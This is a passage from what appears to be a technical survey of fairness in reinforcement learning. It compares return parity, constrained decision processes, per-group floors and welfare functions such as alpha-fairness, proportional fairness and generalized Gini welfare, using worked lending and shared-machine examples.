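A deeper problem, which also affects the merit rule, is that the returns in these lending experiments belong to the bank. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object to measuring group fairness by the decision-maker's utility when the decision-maker's interests differ from the group's, as in repeated loan applications. A bank could earn the same from two groups by making a few safe loans to one and many risky loans to the other. Chi and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because the rewards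 are the users' own ratings.

### Equal scores and the price of fairness

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare people's states rather than their rewards. They call a policy fair if the groups' mean scores differ by at most α after the policy has acted. In their view, this obliges a lender to invest in the group that starts behind. A policy can meet this definition and still violate return parity. If a lender refuses one group for years and then helps it catch up, the final scores are equal but the group has received fewer loans.

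Jabbari and Wang closely follow the model of Liu and colleagues, and they classify applicants by how a loan affects both the bank and the applicant. In the lending example above, applicants with a repayment chance of 0.9 are profitable and can expect their scores to rise. Those at 0.7 lose the bank money but can still expect their scores to rise, so Jabbari and Wang call them investment candidates. A loan to someone at 0.2 harms both the bank and the applicant.

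The price of fairness is the largest share of the best possible profit, across all populations and parameters, that the lender gives up by choosing the best fair policy. Jabbari and Wang show that in a single round this share approaches 1 as α approaches 0, so the lender can lose nearly all of that profit.

The proof uses two equally large groups whose scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are almost the same. Everyone in the better-off group repays. Members of the other group repay just often enough for the bank to break even, and their scores hardly change on average. Suppose a repaid loan adds 0.5 to a score and α is 0.05. Lending to the whole better-off group would open a gap of about 0.5 between the groups' average scores, so the bank may lend to only about a tenth of that group. All the bank's profit comes from the better-off group, so the bank loses about 90% of its profit.

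The price can still be near 1 when the groups' whole score distributions are nearly identical. Jabbari and Wang put most of both groups at one low score, where loans would harm everyone, and spread only a small fraction as in the previous case. This result covers only policies that refuse the harmful loans, and it depends on a very small α. If the fraction is 1%, lending to all of the better-off borrowers raises their group's mean by only 0.005, so an α of 0.05 would cost the bank nothing. On both real and synthetic credit scores, the price fell to zero once α was large enough, though the real scores needed a larger α.

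Over many rounds, fairness can reduce the bank's profit only slightly. Jabbari and Wang analyse a policy that lends to everyone who can expect to improve, even if the loan is unprofitable, and keeps lending to those who have always repaid. Nearly all these people eventually reach the maximum score, where the bank earns the most from them. The early losses are finite, so their share of the total shrinks over time. If they add up to 100 and the best policy earns 10 per round, the bank loses 10% of the best policy's earnings after 100 rounds and 1% after 1,000. In the limit, the loss is at most proportional to the chance that a borrower fails to repay. It vanishes if the lender can observe enough loans to each person before revising that person's score.

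The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. In the version with one loan per revision, everyone who can expect to improve must have a very small chance of failure, and each success must cut that chance to a third or less. If the chance is at most 1%, a borrower can be unprofitable only when a default costs the bank more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. The theorem does not cover the applicants at 0.7, for whom investment seems most relevant. The policy also never lends to people whom a loan would harm on average. The tolerance α has to be large enough to cover the gap this leaves between groups, so a group with many such people can stay behind and still count as fairly treated.

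For the long-run experiment, Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds instead of using the real credit scores. The investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit and one that forced the expected gap to zero every round. It did so even though repayment chances did not improve as quickly as the theorem assumes.

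But the parameters listed for the baseline synthetic data suggest a different explanation for the policy's success. The lender gains 2 if a loan is repaid and loses 2 if it isn't, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. A loan is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 50%, but it raises the borrower's score on average only when that chance is above 87.5%. If the long-run experiment used these figures, it had no investment candidates, meaning borrowers whose loans would lose money on average but raise their scores. In that case, the policy won by refusing profitable loans that would have lowered people's scores, which supports patience but gives little evidence about investing in weaker borrowers.

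### Equality by making everyone worse off

Parity restricts the gap between groups, which can be closed by lowering the better-off group as well as by raising the other. Suppose agent B at the shared machine has only two steps' worth of work, so its return cannot exceed 2, while agent A could earn 32 in the remaining eight steps. Exact return parity limits A to 2 as well, which leaves the machine idle for 7.5 of the ten steps on average without any benefit to B.

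A decision-maker that maximises the total return will not reduce returns needlessly, but it will lower one group's average return to match the other's whenever raising the other's is impossible or would reduce the total more. In the lending example, if the disadvantaged group had 900 applicants and the other group 100, demographic parity would lead the bank to approve 20% of each. The disadvantaged group would get the same loans as before, while the other group's approval rate would fall from 70% to 20%. The large one-round loss of return that Jabbari and Wang found has a similar cause, since the lender must refuse people who would certainly repay and benefit.

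One reply is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the difference between groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compared the two aims on American credit data, using rejection rates as the groups' losses. Both aims lowered the cutoff for Black applicants. Minimising the difference also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at one setting, while minimising the worst-off group's loss left it almost unchanged.

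They also found that the fairer policy can be better for the lender once people's scores have changed. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender little at first. If the borrower repays, they return as a more profitable customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. A lender that ignored fairness set the cutoff for Black applicants at about 655. When a repayment added 37.5 points to a score, every policy that gave fairness less weight than the one with a cutoff of about 620 was a poor choice, because some fairer policy was at least as good for the lender. When a repayment added 75 or 150 points, the same was true with cutoffs of about 580 and 550.

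But protecting the worst-off group from rejection does not protect it from harmful loans. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with a lender that aims for accuracy and so also counts refusing someone who would repay as an error. In a simulation where scores could only fall, extra lending made Black applicants less likely to repay later. The fairness measure improved, and so did the lender's accuracy, because more of its later refusals were correct.

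Blandin and Kash respond by rewarding the decision-maker's utility, each group's level of qualification, and a small difference in qualification between groups. With suitable weights, their method is guaranteed to satisfy a "no-harm" principle. Rewarding the level of qualification as well as a small gap moves group fairness closer to a welfare function.

### What an average hides

An average can also hide who within a group benefits. Suppose Black women and white men each have a return of 10, while Black men and white women have 0. If the four groups are equally large, the average is 5 for each race and each gender, so return parity holds for both attributes even though half the population gets nothing. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their comparison of means does not protect individuals or prevent this pattern, known as fairness gerrymandering.

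The decision-maker can add the four smaller groups to the comparison as further constraints on the policy. Jabbari and Wang also suggest comparing whole distributions of scores instead of means, and Bisimulator partly does this by matching people at corresponding ranks. Comparing distributions would reveal when two groups have equal averages but different spreads, though it would not detect inequality within the groups if both had the same distribution.

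Shrinking each group to one person removes the inequality that group averages hide. But it makes levelling down more severe, because exact parity would limit everyone to the return that the person with the poorest prospects can earn.

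## Fairness as a constraint on a policy

Return parity is one constraint that a decision-maker can place on its choice of policy. A bank can instead guarantee each group a minimum return, or equalise approval rates at every step and not only over the whole run. In each case, it pursues its own goal, such as profit, using only policies that satisfy the constraint. For the shared machine, where the goal is the total return, the choice of constraint makes a large difference.

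| Rule | Expected returns (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | (40, 0) | 40 |
| B's return is at least 2 | (32, 2) | 34 |
| The returns differ by at most 5 | (12, 7) | 19 |
| A and B have equal chances at every step | (20, 5) | 25 |

### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transitions and reward, plus a list of further reward functions C₁, …, C_N with limits θ₁, …, θ_N. The decision-maker looks for the policy π that maximises

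J(π) subject to J(π; Cₙ) ≤ θₙ for every n,

where J(π) is the expected return and J(π; Cₙ) is the expected return with Cₙ in place of the ordinary reward. An engineer might use Cₙ to limit a robot's fuel consumption. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use the same form to limit differences between groups.

A minimum return can be written as an upper limit by changing the sign of the reward. For example, requiring B's expected return to be at least 2 is the same as requiring the expected return of −r_B to be at most −2. Parity within a tolerance ε needs two limits, one for each direction of the gap.

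### Parity inside a linear program

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021), the later version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, shows how to compute the best policy under parity when the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities. Here R is the bank's reward and ρ is the applicant's. The state records the applicant's group and credit history.

The unknowns are the entries λ(s, a) of the discounted occupancy measure, scaled so that they add up to 1. The bank maximises Σ λ(s, a) R(s, a), with all entries non-negative, under two conditions:

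- For every state s′, Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) D(s′) + γ Σ λ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a). Here D gives the starting probabilities and P the transition probabilities.
- |(1/p_maj) Σ_maj λρ − (1/p_min) Σ_min λρ| ≤ ε. The sums run over the states of the majority and the minority, and p_maj and p_min are the groups' shares of the population.

The first condition ensures that some policy produces these entries, and the second requires parity. Both are linear, so a standard solver can find the best policy. In the lending case, each group's average is the discounted share of its applications that end in an offer, and an ε of 0.05 allows a gap of up to five percentage points.

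Wen and colleagues remark that constrained decision processes usually bound a cost, whereas fairness requires two groups' statistics to match. In this program the difference is small, because the gap between the groups is itself an expected return, with a reward of ρ/p_maj in the majority's states and −ρ/p_min in the minority's.

That step works only if nobody changes group. If people could change groups, the sum over the majority's states would mix people who started in different groups. The bank would have to track two starting populations under one shared policy, and the problem would no longer be linear. For such cases, Wen and colleagues offer a second algorithm that doesn't need a model of the transitions but may not find the best policy.

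The program also lets the bank give two people with the same record different chances of a loan because they belong to different groups. The bank may be unable to apply the program's solution where the law forbids lenders to use group membership.

### When fairness requires a lottery

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. Wen and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy under parity, and that in some processes no policy satisfies parity.

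The lending model shows why randomising can help. Suppose a repaid loan of 1 earns 0.5, each denial adds 1 to β, and everyone applies twice, with no discounting. Majority applicants start with α = 3 and β = 1, which gives an estimated repayment chance of 0.75, and minority applicants start with α = 3 and β = 2, which gives 0.6. The groups are equally large, and the rule requires the same expected number of offers in each. Profit figures cover one applicant from each group.

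| Policy | Offers, majority | Offers, minority | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without the rule | 1.75 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Best fair policy that never randomises | 2 | 2 | 0.050 |
| Best fair policy | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.151 |

Without the rule, the bank lends to majority applicants, lends again to those who repay, and refuses the minority both times. If it treated minority applicants the same way as the majority, they would average 1.6 offers each, because only 60% of them would repay the first loan. A bank that never randomises can't lower the majority's average to exactly 1.6, so its best fair option is to lend to everyone twice. If it can randomise, it can instead use a lottery to give about 91% of majority applicants the usual treatment and the other 9% no offers.

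The bank refuses profitable borrowers by lottery only to make two averages equal. If the rule allowed a gap of 0.15 offers, the bank could drop the lottery and earn 0.175. Parity also differs from the merit rule of Jabbari and colleagues, which does not reduce a decision-maker's return once it knows the long-run values. Under parity, the bank loses almost half its profit even though it knows every probability.

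Wen and colleagues also show that a fair policy always exists if the agents' reward depends only on the action and not on the state. For example, a loan offer counts as a reward of 1, whoever receives it, so the bank can always equalise offers by giving every applicant the same chance of one. This argument would fail if the reward were the applicant's later credit score.

### Feedback ignored and feedback feared

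In simulations of this lending model, Wen and colleagues compared their method with two that don't model the feedback. The optimistic method, which assumes that decisions never change anyone's credit record, learned unfair policies. The conservative method, which assumes that the records may change in the worst possible way at each step, learned fair policies that performed poorly for the bank.

The two-application example suggests how both failures arise. If the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.6, it approves every first application in both groups. At the second application it still approves everyone in the majority but only 60% of the minority, because the estimate for minority defaulters has fallen to 0.5. To guarantee parity however the records change, the bank must offer loans at the same rate whatever the record, which prevents it from selecting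 good borrowers and means its profit could be at most 0.05.

### At every step or over the whole run

In the best fair policy above, the bank approves 91% of the majority and all of the minority at the first application, then 69% of the majority and 60% of the minority at the second. Deng and colleagues' stepwise rule forbids both gaps, even though they cancel out over the whole run.

In the example, the stricter rule lowers the bank's profit only slightly, from 0.151 to 0.145. The bank can approve everyone at the first application and 60% of each group at the second. However, it then refuses a second loan to one in five majority borrowers who repaid the first, instead of turning away 9% of the majority at the first application.

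Computing such policies is harder in the model of Deng and colleagues, though equal approval rates at each step are still linear conditions on the occupancy measure. The bank sees an applicant's score but not whether the applicant is qualified, so it must give qualified and unqualified people with the same score the same chance of approval. Expressing that condition with occupancy measures requires multiplying unknowns together. The resulting quadratic problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

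The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities at first. It starts with a loose tolerance and tightens it as data accumulate. After k episodes, the unfairness is at most on the order of k^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that every state can follow every other and that the best fair policy approves some people and refuses others at every score. A fair policy always exists in this setting, since a bank can approve everyone.

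In an experiment with American credit scores, the learner made eight decisions per episode about white and Black applicants. The bank's reward was deliberately unequal between the groups. A good loan to one group earned nine times as much as a good loan to the second group at the same score, while a bad loan to the second group cost nine times as much as a bad loan to the first. At a given reward, the constrained learner was less unfair than one that subtracted a penalty for unfairness from its reward.

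Treating the groups equally at each step doesn't necessarily keep them equally well off. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a group can still do badly in the long run if the bank's reward doesn't reflect the group's well-being. In the two-application example, the minority gets as many loans as the majority but defaults on more of them, so its members' credit records are damaged more.

### Testing a policy before using it

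If an algorithm guarantees only that unfairness shrinks over time, the people in the early episodes bear its mistakes. RobinHood, the algorithm introduced in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by learning from records of past decisions. It accepts several definitions of fairness, including ones that users write themselves, and users set the largest acceptable probability that it returns an unfair policy.

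To respect that probability, the algorithm must allow for chance in the data by using a confidence bound on the unfairness, not just the measured average. Suppose a rule limits an average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.10, and a candidate policy's measured harm is 0.08. With Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the observations are independent and bounded, it takes about 3,700 observations to be 95% confident that the true average is below 0.10. If the observations have a standard deviation of 0.2, a t-test needs about 270, but its guarantee depends on the sample average being roughly normally distributed.

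Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system with real users, German credit records, and American data on reoffending. RobinHood found fair policies in all three and performed competitively with other bandit algorithms. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes RobinHood's search for a policy as black-box optimisation and notes that this is hard to apply to large datasets with many features.

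RobinHood treats each decision separately, so its guarantee doesn't cover how one loan affects the next application. The guarantee limits only the chance of returning an unfair policy, so an algorithm that never returned a policy would satisfy it. The user needs enough data to get a useful policy.

### Staying within the limit while learning

Song and colleagues show how a learner that collects its own data can keep the gap between groups' expected returns within ε in every episode, even though it can't test every policy in advance. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The groups may respond differently to the same action, and each has its own policy. When the system performs several tasks, the limit applies to each task separately.

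Because its estimates are uncertain, the learner checks each policy against the worst case. It compares a high estimate of one group's return with a low estimate of the other's, then does the reverse, and may use the policy only if both gaps are within ε. At first, the estimates may be too uncertain for any policy to pass, so the learner needs a starting policy already known to be fair, with a gap of at most ε₀, which is smaller than ε. It uses this policy until the worst-case estimate of the policy's gap falls to halfway between ε₀ and ε, which is 0.7 when ε = 1 and ε₀ = 0.4.

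The bound on regret depends on how far the starting policy's difference in returns between groups, ε₀, is below the allowed difference, ε. The main term is proportional to 1/(ε − ε₀), so it doubles if the gap halves. The need for a starting policy is a more serious restriction, because a bank would have to know a policy that gives nearly equal returns to groups whose reactions it has not yet observed.

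Song and colleagues tested the method on simulated swimmers moving along a chain of seven states, in two groups that faced different currents. One task rewarded reaching the far end, and the other rewarded passing the third state. An earlier algorithm by Satija and colleagues, trained to be fair on the first task, was clearly unfair on the second. Similarly, a recommender system could equalise clicks between groups while one group gradually leaves the platform.

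For larger problems, an approximate version of the method updates one group's policy at a time and may miss the best combination. In six experiments, the groups were simulated robots with different bodies or physical conditions, running forwards and backwards. The largest gap between their returns was 17% to 58% smaller than with a version of the earlier algorithm that alternated between the tasks. The method can therefore reduce gaps in difficult control problems, but differences between robot bodies do not represent differences between social groups well.

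### A floor for every overlapping group

The number of constraints grows quickly when groups overlap. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce about a million combinations (2²⁰). In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) set a minimum expected reward for each group and find policies without checking every group. Each state belongs to one or more groups, and the reward earned there counts for all of them.

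A floor avoids the levelling down that parity can cause. In the earlier case where B had only two steps' worth of work, a floor of 2 for each agent leaves A with 32 rather than the 2 it gets under parity.

Eaton and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which looks for neglected groups. In FairFictRL, the version they tested, a round has three steps:

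1. The regulator looks at the average of the learner's past policies. If some groups are below the floor, it puts a fixed weight on the one that is furthest below. Otherwise, it sets all weights to zero.
2. The learner adds this weighted group reward, averaged over past rounds, to the ordinary reward. It then solves a standard single-reward problem.
3. The learner adds the resulting policy to its collection.

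The final answer is a lottery over the collected policies. The regulator needs only a method for finding the group with the largest shortfall, not a list of all the groups. FairFictRL is guaranteed to reach a solution only in the limit and may be exponentially slow in the worst case. Eaton and colleagues also give algorithms with much better guarantees for problems with few states or for groups with a suitable structure, such as those defined by combinations of attributes.

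The experiment used a small network in which better-connected points gave higher rewards. The learner moved between points, which formed three groups with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without a floor on each group's reward, the best policy was to move quickly to a point with a reward of 0.3 and stay there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, FairFictRL brought all three above the floor within a few rounds. As Eaton and colleagues raised the floor, the groups' rewards became more equal and the total reward fell.

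If moving between points took no time, a floor of 0.04 per group would reduce the total from 0.30 to 0.20 per step. Earning 0.04 from each of the two lower-reward groups would take 40% and 20% of the steps, and the remaining 40% would yield 0.12. The highest possible floor would be about 0.055, with a total of about 0.16.

Three non-overlapping groups are a weak test of a method designed for a huge number of overlapping ones. The definition also causes trouble at that scale, because each group's reward is a total, not an average per member, so a small group needs as much reward as a large one. If a million separate combinations of attributes must all reach the same floor, that floor can be at most a millionth of the total reward. Eaton and colleagues allow a different floor for each group, which would help, but then someone has to choose all the floors.

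Another problem with the lottery is that the learner meets the floors only on average over the policies it might draw. In the earlier example, tossing a coin for all ten steps at the machine would meet a floor of 5 for each agent, even though one of them always ends up with nothing. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy's shortfall without letting another policy's surplus offset it, so the coin toss would no longer meet the floors.

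### Choosing the limit

A regulator who can estimate the groups' returns can check whether a policy meets a constraint without knowing the bank's profit or accepting its goals. The bank can also calculate how much profit it would lose under each limit. In the machine example, raising B's guaranteed return from 2 to 3 lowers the total return from 34 to 31.

That trade-off doesn't determine whether B should have 2 or 3, so someone has to choose the limit on other grounds. The choice can matter for individuals even when it hardly affects the totals. In the lending example, a tolerance of 0.15 offers determines whether 9% of majority applicants lose both loans.

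If the limit is too strict, no policy meets it. For example, no policy at the machine can guarantee both agents a return of 9, so (8, 8) and (40, 0) both fail that constraint, although (8, 8) comes much closer to meeting it. When rewards can't be negative, every policy meets a floor of zero, so that floor protects neither agent.

Once a policy meets the limit, the constraint does not require it to help the worse-off agent further. Suppose B earned 3.9 per step at the machine instead of 1, almost as much as A. With a guarantee of 2 for B, a decision-maker that maximises the total would still give B only about half a step out of ten and A the rest. In FairFictRL, the regulator likewise stops adding weight to groups once all of them reach the floor.

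Eaton and colleagues point out that the decision-maker can instead maximise the floor itself, which leads to (8, 8) at the original machine. This avoids having to choose a limit in advance, but it makes fairness the decision-maker's goal in place of the total return.

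## Fairness over agents' long-run returns

Maximising the lowest return is one version of value-based fairness. In general, the decision-maker looks for the policy π that maximises

F(V₁(π), …, V_N(π)),

where Vᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return from the starting state and F is a welfare function. Ju and colleagues state the problem in this form and then consider several choices of F. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same form for agents who act for themselves, with π as their joint policy.

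The score depends only on expected returns, so taking turns at the machine scores the same as the earlier coin toss. How often and in what order the decision-maker serves the agents affects the score only by changing those returns.

### Efficiency, symmetry and transfers

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) lists the three properties that writers on welfare functions usually want F to have: impartiality, equity and efficiency.

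- Efficiency: if one value vector is at least as high for every agent and higher for someone, it must score higher.
- Symmetry, or impartiality: exchanging two agents' returns must leave the score unchanged.
- The transfer principle, or equity: moving some return from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must raise the score. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

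Unlike a measure of equality, a welfare function takes efficiency into account. Jain's index, a measure of equality, is the square of the total return divided by N times the sum of the squared returns, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all returns are equal. In the shared-machine example, returns of (8, 8) and (1, 1) both score 1, even though the decision-maker can produce (1, 1) by leaving the machine idle for most of the ten steps. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, trains policies with a welfare function and reports Jain's index when evaluating them.

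Symmetry is reasonable only if the agents have equal claims. Weng (2019), in another paper titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the agents are identical in every respect relevant to the problem. If one patient needs treatment more urgently than another, a symmetric F can reflect this only through the rewards.

The transfer principle applies only when one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Moving 3 units from A to B would turn (20, 5) into (17, 8) and must raise the score, but no policy at the machine can do that, because B gains only 1 unit for every 4 that A loses. The three properties don't determine whether a transfer with such a loss is worthwhile, and welfare functions differ mainly in which of these transfers they count as improvements.

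### Five welfare functions

| Welfare function | F(V₁, …, V_N) |
|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | Σ Vᵢ |
| Max-min (egalitarian) | the smallest Vᵢ |
| Proportional fairness (Nash welfare) | Σ log Vᵢ, or equally the product of the Vᵢ |
| Alpha-fairness, for α > 0 and α ≠ 1 | Σ Vᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) |
| Generalized Gini welfare | w₁V₍₁₎ + … + w_N V₍N₎, where V₍₁₎ is the lowest value, V₍N₎ the highest, and w₁ ≥ … ≥ w_N ≥ 0 |

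The sum of agents' returns violates the transfer principle, since a transfer doesn't change it. It can also favour very uneven outcomes. Fan and colleagues point out that it ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4).

Max-min violates efficiency, because (8, 8) and (8, 20) have the same minimum. With three or more agents it also violates the transfer principle, since a transfer between two agents who are both above the minimum leaves the minimum unchanged. Weng describes a common fix, lexicographic max-min, which breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on. Lexicographic max-min still ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), however many agents would have received 100.

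Alpha-fairness has all three properties when returns are positive. It approaches the sum as α falls to 0, becomes proportional fairness at α = 1 and approaches max-min as α grows without limit. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses alpha-fairness as the training objective for several agents that learn together. Generalized Gini welfare has all three properties if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing, as Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) require in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It gives the same ranking as the sum if the weights are equal, and becomes max-min if all the weight is on the lowest return.

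The scores themselves can be hard to interpret. At α = 2, the returns (20, 5) score −1/20 − 1/5 = −0.25. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the alpha-fair sum with a power mean,

((1/N) Σ Vᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

which ranks policies in the same order. If every agent has the same return, the power mean equals that return. At α = 2, the power mean of (20, 5) is 8, so (20, 5) is exactly as good as (8, 8), although its total is 9 units higher.

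### The shared machine under each function

Under alpha-fairness, a small increase in agent i's return raises the score by Vᵢ^(−α) per unit. A small increase for B therefore raises the score as much as an increase (V_A/V_B)^α times as large for A. At (20, 5), where A has four times as much as B, this factor is 2 at α = ½, 4 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2.

Moving one step from A to B costs A 4 units and gives B 1. The decision-maker should keep moving steps as long as a unit for B is worth more than 4 units for A, and stop when

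(V_A/V_B)^α = 4.

If A gets x of the ten steps on average, then V_A = 4x and V_B = 10 − x, and the condition becomes

x/(10 − x) = 4^((1−α)/α).

The last column of the table gives the power mean, the return that would be equally good if both agents received it.

| Welfare function | Steps for A | Returns (A, B) | Total | Equally good return for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | (40, 0) | 40 | 20 |
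| Alpha-fairness, α = ½ | 8 | (32, 2) | 34 | 12.5 |
| Proportional fairness, α = 1 | 5 | (20, 5) | 25 | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 3.3 | (13.3, 6.7) | 20 | 8.9 |
| Max-min | 2 | (8, 8) | 16 | 8 |

As α rises, B's return grows from 0 to 8 and the total falls from 40 to 16. Proportional fairness (α = 1) gives the agents equal time, however much each earns per step. Above α = 1, the more productive agent gets less than half the time. Max-min fairness gives each agent time in inverse proportion to what it earns per step.

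### Why generalized Gini welfare jumps

With two agents, generalized Gini welfare has one weight for the lower return and another for the higher. Weights of (2/3, 1/3) count the worse-off agent twice as heavily, but maximizing welfare still gives A all ten steps, because returns of (40, 0) score 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 40 = 13.3, while (20, 5) scores 10 and (8, 8) scores 8. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), (40, 0) scores 4 and (8, 8) is best.

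The best division changes when the weights are (0.8, 0.2), where every division from (40, 0) to (8, 8) scores 8. If the weight on the lower return is less than 0.8, A gets everything, and if it is more, the returns are equal. Even the standard Gini index, whose weights for two people are (3/4, 1/4), leaves B with nothing.

Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, distinguish two ways to favour the worse-off. One gives less weight to each additional unit as a person's return grows, as alpha-fairness does. The other weights people by rank. If the worse-off person has weight 2/3 and the better-off person 1/3, a unit for B is worth 2 units for A, whether A is slightly or far ahead. Since A loses four units for each unit B gains, no transfer is worthwhile. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a unit for B is worth 9 for A, so transfers remain worthwhile until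 B catches up.

Araar and Duclos combine the two methods. For example, applying the weights (2/3, 1/3) to the logarithms of the returns gives (13.3, 6.7) at the machine, the same result as alpha-fairness with α = 2. A small change in the weights now changes the returns only slightly.

The sudden switch is an extreme case, because the machine always converts A's return into B's at the same rate. If A had only eight steps' worth of work, even the weights (2/3, 1/3) would lead to (32, 2). In larger problems the rate may change many times, so the jumps can be smaller. Mild-looking weights may still have no effect, so a designer who chooses them should check what they do.

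### Bargains, networks and incomes

Proportional fairness has the oldest of these origins. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two rational people with equal bargaining skill should each expect to gain from a deal. He measured gains from the point where they fail to cooperate and treated the unit of each person's utility as arbitrary. He then made three assumptions about the solution:

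- No available deal is better for both people.
- If the available deals are symmetric, both people gain equally.
- If some deals become unavailable but the solution remains available, it is still the solution.

Nash proved that, under these assumptions, the two people must maximise the product of their gains. The proof rescales each person's utility so that the deal with the highest product becomes (1, 1). In the machine example, this means dividing A's returns by 20 and B's by 5. The possible returns then lie on a line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so by symmetry the solution is the midpoint, (1, 1), which is (20, 5) in the original units. In general the rescaled set isn't symmetric, so Nash encloses it in a larger symmetric set whose solution is (1, 1). By the third assumption, (1, 1) is also the solution of the smaller set.

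Engineers reached the same formula by asking how computer connections should share a network. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, credit Kelly with the definition of proportional fairness used there. A feasible list of returns V* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible list V,

Σ (Vᵢ − Vᵢ*) / Vᵢ* ≤ 0.

In other words, no alternative produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Moving from (32, 2) to (20, 5) lowers A's return by 37.5% and raises B's by 150%, so (32, 2) fails the test. Moving back raises A's return by 60% and lowers B's by 60%, so the changes cancel.

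Mo and Walrand introduced the alpha family to cover the range between proportional fairness and max-min. Their formula also allows a different weight for each user, which breaks symmetry. They show that if connections share only one link, every α above 0 divides the capacity equally, because giving one connection a unit always takes one unit from another. In their simulation of five connections with different delays, the standard protocol TCP Reno produced throughputs between 2,159 and 6,723. Their proportionally fair protocol narrowed the range to between 3,479 and 4,373, and the total rose slightly.

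The choice of α starts to matter when one connection uses two links in a row and two others use one link each. If each link has a capacity of 6, the possible divisions include the following.

| Rule | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Proportional fairness | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Max-min | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Mo and Walrand call the fair division of such a network controversial. Max-min fairness equalises the rates, but the long connection then uses twice as much capacity as either of the others because its traffic occupies both links. Under proportional fairness, each connection uses 4 units of capacity in total. Proportional fairness likewise equalises the agents' use of the machine rather than what they get from it.

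Rank weights come from the measurement of income inequality. Reinforcement learning researchers trace generalized Gini welfare to *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981). The generalized family includes the standard Gini index but also allows other decreasing weights, so a user can choose how strongly to favour the worst off.

### Advantages over rules and constraints

A welfare function can be used without defining protected groups. B does badly at the machine because it earns less per step, not because of race or gender, and F can take this into account without data on either agent's attributes. A welfare function also uses the agents' own returns, whereas the merit rule of Jabbari and colleagues ranks actions by the decision-maker's return. The designer still has to decide who counts as an agent, and treating groups as agents hides inequality within them.

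A constraint can be impossible to meet, like the floor of 9 at the machine, but a welfare function ranks whatever policies are available. Proportional fairness fails to do this when one agent gets nothing under every policy, because the product is then always 0 and all policies tie, however differently they treat the other agents. Ju and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every reward is above some positive minimum.

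Welfare functions that satisfy efficiency also avoid the waste that exact return parity can cause. In the earlier case where B had only two steps' worth of work, proportional fairness gives (32, 2), because any gain for A that doesn't harm B raises the score. Plain max-min doesn't guarantee this result, because the minimum is 2 whether A receives 2 or 32.

A welfare function, unlike a floor, can keep helping the worse-off agent after that agent reaches a set minimum. At the original machine, a floor of 2 for B and alpha-fairness with α = ½ both lead to (32, 2). But if B earned 3.9 per step, the floor would still guarantee B only 2, while the same alpha-fairness would give about (20.3, 19.3), with a total about half a unit below the maximum of 40.

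Weng tested generalized Gini welfare on simulated traffic lights at an intersection with eight lanes. The average wait was about 421 time steps with a standard learner that minimised waiting over all lanes and 427 with the fair version, an increase of 1.5%, but the fair version made waits much more even across lanes. The experiment was preliminary and covered only one intersection, but it shows that fairness can reduce overall performance far less than it did at the shared machine.

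### Who chooses the welfare function

The main complaint about value-based fairness is that someone must choose the function F. In the machine example, that choice determines whether B gets nothing or as much as A. The choice is more concrete when posed as a question about how many units A should give up for B to gain one when A has four times as much as B. An answer of 2 corresponds to α = ½, and an answer of 16 corresponds to α = 2. People will give different answers, and Weng says only that the right function depends on the application.

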